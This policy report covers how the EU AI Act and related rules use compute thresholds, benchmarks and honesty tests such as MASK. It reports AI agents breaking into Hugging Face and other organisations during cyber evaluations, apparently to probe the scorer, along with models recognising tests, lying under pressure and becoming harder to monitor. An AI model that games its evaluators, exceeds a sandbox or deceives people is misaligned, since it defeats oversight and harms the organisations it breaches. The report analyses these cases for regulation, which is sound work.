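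OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This makes faulty tests worse, because a model that has memorized the expected answer can pass where a model with a different correct solution fails. A developer's model could then exceed the legal threshold because its training data included test problems.

Using a reference model helps with some of these problems. When someone corrects a benchmark, the regulator can run GPT-4o on the new version and adjust the threshold to match its score. But this works only while the reference model remains available, and companies regularly withdraw old models.

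Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend replacing weak benchmarks and updating the threshold every six months. That may be often enough to keep up with the science, but it is difficult for lawmakers. If the Commission put the benchmarks into a delegated act, the European Parliament and the member states would have three months to object, which is half the time between updates. Training runs typically last two to six months, so the threshold could change while a developer is training a model.

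### Predictability against validity

Developers can plan around a training-compute threshold more easily than a benchmark score. Once a developer has reserved its chips, it knows roughly whether its model will cross the threshold, but it can learn the model's benchmark scores only after paying for the training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds because developers can measure computation early, outsiders can verify it, and it correlates with capabilities and risks. They recommend using the thresholds to identify models that deserve further scrutiny.

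Computation is also harder to keep artificially low than a benchmark score. Using less of it usually makes the product worse, whereas deliberately underperforming on a known test may not affect a model's other abilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions and let the regulator's result override the developer's. They also expect concern for reputation to discourage deliberately low scores, since customers see the same results. This is reasonable for famous benchmarks, but less so for a software test in which a developer can lower the score by giving the model poor tools.

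Industry opinion is divided. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, accepts computation as an imperfect measure for now and says that benchmarks change too often to give legal certainty. But it also asks for an alternative based on capabilities. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that FLOP thresholds may quickly become a poor guide to risk as small specialised models improve, and calls for the Commission to reconsider them. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters.

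Computing power is most useful as a measure before training, when the developer has no model to test but can estimate FLOPs easily and fairly accurately. Once the model exists, its performance is better evidence of capability than the computing power used to train it. Article 51 already allows the Commission to use both, with the FLOP threshold as an early warning and test results as evidence for a rebuttal or a designation. Meta could cite Llama's modest index in a rebuttal, and the Commission could cite DeepSeek-V3's high one in a designation. Neither decision would have to depend on a few points on one benchmark.

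Neither computing power nor benchmark scores show whether a model is dangerous. In a companion study, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend reserving the more costly safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or serve high-risk uses. Under that plan, a model with a wrongly low capability index might never undergo the tests that could reveal a problem.

### Whether the Commission has moved the line

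The official text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The Digital Omnibus did not change that number or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission must amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but the article gives no date.

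*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the computing-power threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gives low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. This suggests that a new FLOP figure is closer than an official set of benchmarks. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

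Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 so that the Commission's staff can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for planning staffing. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a higher threshold. If the aim were instead to cover every model with a given ability, more efficient training could justify a lower one.

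Even a threshold of 10^26 might become outdated. The computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that pace continued, a threshold set in 2023 would have to rise about tenfold every 17 to 20 months to stay equally close to the frontier, and would reach about 10^27 by late 2026.

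## The EU Code of Practice and the evaluations it asks for

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to do this. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Code has detailed requirements for testing a model, but each provider sets its own limit on how dangerous the model may be.

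### A voluntary route to compliance

The Code has 12 commitments. Two, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The other ten form the Safety and Security chapter and apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, puts the number of such providers at 5 to 15 worldwide.

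In August 2025 the European Commission assessed the Code as adequate and confirmed it as an official compliance tool. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

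The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard for those models appears, and only compliance with the standard would give them a presumption of conformity. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards covering only high-risk systems, so nobody is yet drafting one for these models at its request.

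The most likely reason for the delay is that the science is too young. The Code's preamble calls finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge". The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body, notes that frontier capability tests lack technical standards, so assessors design their studies inconsistently. A code is also easier to revise than a standard. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended a review about every two years, whereas the first harmonised AI standard took more than three years from request to citation.

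The European Commission's list of September 2026 names 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

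### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is unusually good at writing software. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, it must first write a framework describing how it will assess and limit systemic risks, and confirm the framework at least two weeks before release. During development, it runs quick, often automated tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training computation. It then does a full assessment before release.

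The company begins by identifying the risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control over the model, offensive cyber capabilities, and harmful manipulation. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a hospital's network. It then analyses the risk using tests of the model and information from other sources.

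Next, the company compares the results with its acceptance criteria, which include risk tiers. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. It reports these steps to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Each company writes its own tiers, and the Code has no equivalent of China's 90% pass mark. One provider might reserve its strictest cyber tier for models that can break into a well-defended network without human help. Another might apply it to models that help a beginner attack a poorly defended one. The same model could then need the strongest safeguards at the second company and weaker ones at the first.

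Providers choose their own tiers, but they must justify them, describe the safeguards each requires, and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", so the AI Office could compare an unusually lax tier with those of rival companies. This lets providers adjust their limits as models change, but it also means that a company that profits from the release makes the first judgement.

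### Evaluation quality and outside evaluators

A test can understate a model's abilities if the testers do not try hard enough. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test network on each independent attempt. Testers who try once will probably see it fail, but a criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in at least once.

The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, or methods that bring out what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must use methods that match the capabilities of likely attackers and the expected use of the model. They may need to give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. They must also minimise deception by the model during the evaluation.

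*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) quotes three further criteria from the Code's third draft. An evaluation should be accurate in its own setting, produce results that carry over to the real world, and give the same answer when repeated under the same conditions. A test on a simulated network could meet the first and last criteria but fail the second if real networks have defences that the simulation lacks.

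Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: the provider has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or it cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must receive adequate access, for instance to the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, an evaluator who sees a refusal cannot tell whether the model could do the task.

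The Frontier Model Forum found that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so the second exception may matter a lot. If several companies prepare releases in the same month, some may truthfully report that no suitable evaluator was available.

### How 194,955 benchmark questions match the Code

Public benchmarks are the easiest evidence for a provider to offer. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how much of the Code such benchmarks cover. They read public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, and selected six sets with 194,955 questions in total. MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, supplied 115,700, and BBQ, a test for social bias, supplied 58,492. The others were CommonsenseQA, Big Bench Hard, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Humanity's Last Exam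 did not appear in the companies' documents, but the researchers included it to see whether a newer benchmark would do better.

The Code lists 13 capabilities, or things a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, and nine propensities, or things a model tends to do, such as inventing facts. The researchers used a language model to label every question with the categories it tested, out of these 22. A question could match several categories.

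To choose the classifier, the researchers compared three language models' labels for 597 questions with those of human experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Gemini matched 54% of the questions (104,640) to the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false or unsupported information as fact. It matched 29% to discriminatory bias and 19% to unreliable performance. Because MMLU dominates these totals, the researchers also calculated each category's share within each benchmark and averaged the six results. Hallucination averaged 61.6%, unreliable performance 31.2% and bias 17.2%.

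Five categories matched no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, collusion between AI systems, and conflict between them. Only five questions concerned autonomy.

The researchers then linked the categories to the Code's four main risks. They had to use their own judgement because the Code does not make these links.

| Risk | Matches in all linked categories | Share given by the study | Matches in the most direct category |
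|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (CBRN capabilities) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber capabilities) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading human oversight) |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is far too high. It consists mostly of questions on hallucination and bias, and a wrong answer to an ordinary MMLU exam question counts as a hallucination, even though a factual error is not manipulation. Similarly, 813 of the 844 matches for loss of control concern misalignment with human values, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

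Prandi and colleagues accept that a language model makes classification errors, but argue that the gaps are too large for errors to explain. The validation supports this argument less well for rare categories than for common ones. If the final counts are right, the 597 questions the experts labelled probably included none of the 31 on offensive cyber capabilities. The high kappa is therefore weak evidence that Gemini can recognise such questions.

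Some of its labels also look wrong. Gemini matched 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam to the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, although the set consists mainly of difficult academic questions. These account for over half of the CBRN matches in the table. The number of hallucination questions also differs by about 2% between the study's tables.

The MMLU test on which companies report scores has about 14,000 questions. The figure of 115,700 equals the number in the whole public download, most of which is training material from other tests. The researchers also found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, but the researchers did not include these among the six benchmarks. The 17 CBRN questions therefore show that general benchmarks cover little of the subject, but they don't measure how much the companies test for it.

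### Benchmarks made for safety

More specialised tests exist. Vanschoren's study, which Fernandez Llorca and colleagues edited for the Joint Research Centre, cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations. It describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature, with tests for phishing, the misuse of code and autonomous attacks. *Bench-2-CoP* therefore finds almost no cyber questions partly because it covers the benchmarks that developers report most often.

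Tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an earlier stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, for example, one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money, which may be a poor guide to how well it would persuade a person. Vanschoren also warns that language models wrote many of the questions in existing safety tests, and that such questions can be unreliable.

Vanschoren proposes using safety benchmarks to help decide which models have systemic risk. Under this "dual-trigger" approach, the Commission would consider both a model's general capabilities, as in the capability index that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed, and its tendency to cause particular harms. All general-purpose models would first take inexpensive capability tests and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps with simulated users. Only models that scored high, raised concerns or were meant for a high-risk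 use would then take the more expensive tests for specific risks.

Vanschoren warns that a model with modest general capabilities can still help someone carry out a nuclear attack or a cyberattack, yet the first-stage tests cover neither danger. A small model trained on virology papers might score low on general knowledge and behave well with simulated users. Its developer could then skip the tests that would reveal the model's biological risks, unless they intended the model for a sensitive use.

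Vanschoren also recommends updating safety benchmarks every six months and letting better methods replace them. A group of experts from several fields would choose the tests and thresholds, which would take some of that work away from the companies.

### What a benchmark score can hide

A benchmark on the right subject can still mislead. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson and colleagues, lists practical faults such as biased data, poor documentation, leaked test questions, and failure to separate real differences from noise. It also criticises the usual practice of testing text models once and in isolation. Many models now process images and interact with people and other software. A model that answers safely in a single exchange may behave differently after hours of work with access to a company's computers.

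Benchmarks are also flawed because developers have a commercial interest in high scores and because no fixed test can cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Prandi and colleagues cite research on "safetywashing", which found that general capability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks. A company may therefore report a better safety score just because it has trained a larger model.

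Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, creates a different problem. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 10% of real sessions but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see dangerous behaviour in only 2% of them. Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not bring it closer to 10%.

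Needham and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use in 2025, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Both did better when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task. Developers have since replaced the models studied, so the figures are more likely to understate current abilities than overstate them. The researchers asked models directly whether they were seeing a test, so the results do not show how often models notice unprompted or change their behaviour.

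More recent evidence comes from a single incident, which can't show how often such behavior occurs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The Code's requirement to minimise deception during tests addresses part of this problem. Access to a model's written reasoning can also help an evaluator notice when the model suspects it is being tested, but only while that reasoning remains informative. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

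### The case that the Code goes beyond benchmarks

Defenders of the Code can accept most of these criticisms, because the Code does not treat benchmarks as sufficient. Besides benchmarks, its third draft listed task-based tests, red-teaming (in which experts try to make a model misbehave), simulations, and studies of human uplift. An uplift study on biology might give beginners a laboratory task, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups. Such a study could reveal a danger that no public benchmark covers.

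Prandi and colleagues make the compatible claim that public benchmarks are insufficient "on their own". They also acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential tests from groups such as METR and Apollo Research. A gap in public benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a provider has broken the Code.

But outsiders find these other methods harder to check. A university can rerun MMLU on a public model for a modest sum, but it cannot repeat a confidential study of a version without safeguards. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised by Uuk, the signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

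### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself and restrict access to them, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

How much of this power the Office can use may depend on its staffing. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people at the Office worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100, with higher pay and faster recruitment. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from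 the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and the other concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

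The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its safety requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. A request is a preliminary step, but a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model and require corrections.

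The main test of these powers soon came from the Hugging Face attack and from Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission by the end of July (Foo, 2026). According to a Euronews report of 14 October, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

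Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from development as well as use. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. Breaking the Code would make it harder for either company to argue that its risk assessment was adequate, though it is not in itself a breach of the Act.

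In early December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

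## Honesty benchmarks and their use by regulators

Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers must consider whether a model tends to deceive people or invent facts, but the Code sets no score for either. Researchers have built benchmarks that could supply one. Some measure accuracy, which is whether a model's assertions match the facts, and others measure honesty, which is whether its assertions match what it otherwise represents as true. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a regulator that picks the wrong benchmark could approve a model that lacks the property the regulator meant to test.

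### A proposal to certify truthful AI

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues made an early case for standards on what AI systems assert in *Truthful AI* (2021). They expected future systems to choose their words to achieve a goal, such as closing a sale, and thought one system might tell tailored falsehoods to millions of people. Laws against fraud and other lies would be hard to apply to such systems, because they often require proof that the speaker intended to deceive or that someone suffered harm. It may be impossible to prove in court that a chatbot intended to deceive, and its owner can claim the falsehood was an accident.

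Their standard therefore prohibits "negligent falsehoods" regardless of intent. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a used car has never been in an accident, although the dealer's file records a crash. An adjudicator could find against the dealer based on the statement and the file, without asking what the chatbot believed or whether the customer lost money. If the previous owner had hidden the crash from everyone, the statement would be false but not negligent.

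Evans and colleagues concluded that a rule on honesty would not be enough by itself. Nobody had a reliable way to identify an AI system's beliefs, and a developer could evade the rule by building a system that is hard to inspect. In a large system, the part that writes a sentence may lack contradictory information held elsewhere in the system. If training rewarded a model both for being honest and for asserting a profitable falsehood, the model could also satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

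Under the proposal, two kinds of institution would apply the standard. A certifier would examine a system before release, and an adjudicator would use recorded conversations to rule on disputed statements afterwards. Certification could be a voluntary label or a condition of entry to an app store, an industry or a country. The two institutions would complement each other, since a certifier cannot foresee every conversation and an adjudicator sees only the statements that someone challenges.

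Either institution would need to decide what is true, which Evans and colleagues treat as a serious danger. A government could appoint sympathetic judges and use the standard for censorship or propaganda. Errors could also become permanent if adjudicators relied on precedent, or on AI systems that earlier rulings had approved. Evans and colleagues propose safeguards that include allowing AI systems to express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, and basing rulings on outside evidence. Having several evaluation bodies would make it harder for one group to control them all, but easier for a group to capture at least one. The US government's demand for "truth-seeking" AI raises the same problem of who decides what is true.

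### What TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and MASK measure

TruthfulQA, released in 2021, has 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. Evans and colleagues quote GPT-3 answering that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans typically use 10% of their brains. Larger models at first did worse because they repeated human misconceptions more often. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that still larger models have since reversed that trend. A high score today may therefore reflect only a model's greater knowledge.

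SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single correct answer such as a name or a date. The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates guessing from declining to answer. But a wrong date doesn't show that the model had the right one available. In tests that require an exact match, a reply marked incorrect may even be right, because the answer key can omit a valid alternative, according to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026).

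MASK, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests honesty more directly. It compares a model's statements under pressure to deceive with its statements without that pressure. A model that gives the same wrong date in both cases counts as inaccurate but honest.

### How MASK identifies a lie

MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each pairs a proposition that has a known answer with a human-written pressure prompt, which gives the model a reason to assert something false without ordering it to lie. One proposition, for example, is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt might ask for a speech by a politician who claims to have ended poverty. Other prompts encourage the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or defend a lie it has already told.

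The test has four steps:

1. The tester gives the model the pressure prompt and records its statement.
2. The tester asks about the same proposition in neutral terms three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check whether the answers are consistent.
3. A second language model, the judge, converts each reply into a position on the proposition, or records that the reply takes none.
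4. A program compares the statement with the belief, meaning the position the model took consistently in step 2. If the two differ, the program counts a lie.

When the prompt itself supplies the relevant facts, the tester skips the neutral questions. The score is then:

honesty score = 1 − (number of lies ÷ number of examples)

A reply that dodges the subject doesn't count as a lie, and neither does any reply from a model with no consistent belief, so both raise the score as much as an honest answer does.

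To check the automated method, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the method's in 86.4% of them. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its replies matched the method's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that the method had classed as honest or a lie.

### What the first results showed

Ren and colleagues published results for 32 models. The table shows the results for six of these models as percentages. The middle column is the percentage of responses that were neither honest nor lies.

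| Model | Honest | Evaded or no belief | Lied | Lied at least once in ten tries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 25.8 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 50.4 | 28.0 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 33.7 | 44.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 25.7 | 53.5 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 73.0 | 13.1 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

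Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered honestly more often than any other model tested, but in fewer than half of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

The scoring formula partly explains that second result. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest lie rate of all 32 and therefore the best honesty score, 86.9%. It answered honestly in only 13.9% of the examples and mostly evaded or had no stable belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, larger models still did worse, but the relationship was weaker. It disappeared when they also gave each model ten tries at every prompt. There is therefore better evidence that greater scale does not make models honest than that it makes them less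 honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that neither size nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty in later tests with MASK's method.

The ten-try column also shows that lies are concentrated in certain situations. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an independent 26.6% chance of lying on every try, it would lie at least once in ten tries on about 95% of prompts (1 − 0.734¹⁰). The actual figure was 42.1%. The model lied repeatedly under some kinds of pressure but not others, so a buyer can learn little about any particular use from an average score.

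### The newest scores from developers

Developers now report MASK results in system cards or model cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. One of the most recent, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, covers a model that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released in August 2026. It gives a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5.

Anthropic published honesty rates of 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 90.3% for Opus 4.6, both below the 95.4% of the older Opus 4.5, according to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview also scored 95.4%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card. These rates are well above the 73.4% that the formula gives for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original study, although Anthropic may have run the test differently.

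Grok 4.6's result, which converts to an honesty rate of 98.1%, doesn't show that the model is more honest than Claude, because SpaceXAI used its own version of the test. That version, "MASK-Rectified", doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, so some replies that the original method counts as lies would pass. Comparing the two models' honesty would require results for both under the same rules.

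### When accuracy and honesty disagree

Suppose a regulator tests two models on 1,000 propositions. Model A's beliefs are correct for 85% of them, but under pressure it contradicts its beliefs in 300 cases, so its honesty score is 70%. Model B's beliefs are correct for 60%, but it contradicts them in 50 cases, so its score is 95%.

Suppose model A lies six times as often as model B, but is more accurate. A passes a rule requiring 80% accuracy and fails one requiring 90% honesty, while B fails the first and passes the second. A regulator who used the accuracy test, believing it measured honesty, would approve A and reject B.

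The standard that Evans and colleagues proposed would look at the statements themselves. Assume that every proposition has a yes-or-no answer, that both models always answer, and that each lies equally often about its correct and mistaken beliefs. A lie about a mistaken belief then happens to be true. Under pressure, the share of true statements would be:

- Model A: 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.64
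- Model B: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59

The two models are now almost level, but their errors need different remedies. A search tool might give Model B the better information it needs, but it wouldn't solve Model A's problem, because Model A often has the right information and asserts the opposite when someone stands to gain from it.

### How a scoring rule changes behaviour

A regulator's choice of scoring rule also affects how developers train their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep inventing facts partly because most benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, so a guess might earn a point but "I don't know" earns nothing.

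They suggest stating a confidence target, *t*, in the test instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the target, *t*, so guessing raises the expected score only in that case. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%, though Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for 75%.

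A model taking a 100-question test might know 60 of the answers and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it can expect 12 more right answers and 28 wrong ones. Under right-or-wrong marking, its expected score is 72 if it guesses and 60 if it abstains. With a 75% target, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing gives an expected score of 60 + 12 − 28 × 3 = −12, and abstaining still gives 60.

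Suppose hospitals compared two medical question-answering systems by the accuracy declared under Article 15 of the AI Act. If that figure were the share of correct answers, a system that guessed when unsure would look better than one that abstained. A penalty for errors would favour the one that abstained, but the confidence required to answer can also be set too high. A model that had to be 90% confident would withhold answers that have an 80% chance of being right, which may be sensible for drug doses but would be unhelpful in a film guide.

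The rule works as intended only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% sure but right only 60% of the time would keep answering under a 75% target and lose 0.6 points per question on average. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides some evidence that models can adjust, reporting that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more often when its instructions stated a higher threshold. But abstaining more often doesn't prove that a model is applying the threshold correctly, a distinction made in the title of another study, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).

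### Deception in existing law

The propensities listed in the EU Code of Practice include tendencies to hallucinate or obscure sources and to use capabilities harmfully, for example to deceive. Two provisions of the AI Act also concern deception. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. To enforce the ban, an authority would have to examine the technique and its effects, and a MASK score would be weak evidence of either. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. This requirement does not cover whether the system's other statements are honest.

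SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, covers a narrower kind of deception. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Neither a lie told during a MASK test nor an ordinary lie to a customer would therefore be reportable.

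US authorities have used consumer-protection law to challenge companies' claims about their AI products. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software for summarising patient records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose what such figures mean and how it calculates them. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

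These cases could matter for honesty scores because a company that advertises a score is making a claim about its product. The "92% honesty rate" in Mashable's headline means that Opus 4.7 lied in about 8% of situations designed to make it lie, but a customer might take it to mean that 8% of everyday answers are lies. A company that used the number in advertising without explaining this could face the same questions as Pieces Technologies.

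### No regulator is known to require an honesty score

As of late 2026, no regulator is known to require a minimum score on MASK, TruthfulQA, SimpleQA or any other test of honesty. China's 90% pass mark for model answers comes closest in form, but it doesn't measure honesty.

The nearest equivalent for honesty is a limit that a developer set for itself. In 2025 xAI committed to releasing a model only if the model lied in fewer than half of the examples in MASK, according to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The post argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the risk that the limit was meant to control.

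A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's explanation that the model was for coding and that xAI did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. That may be a reasonable argument about risk, but xAI made it after the model had exceeded the company's own limit, and no outside body had to agree.

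SB 53 could give such limits more force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer put a MASK limit in that framework, California could fine it for breaching a limit that the state did not set. The risk of a fine would also give developers a reason to set a lenient limit, or none.

### Problems with using the scores in law

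A company that failed a legal honesty test could argue that its model has no beliefs to contradict. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether language models believe anything, and use consistent answers as a practical substitute for belief. The objection that Evans and colleagues raised about training a model to believe a falsehood applies to this substitute. If a car maker trained its chatbot to assert in every context that a faulty brake was safe, the chatbot's answers would be consistent and it would score as honest on MASK. A general accuracy test would probably miss the problem too, because it would have no question about that brake.

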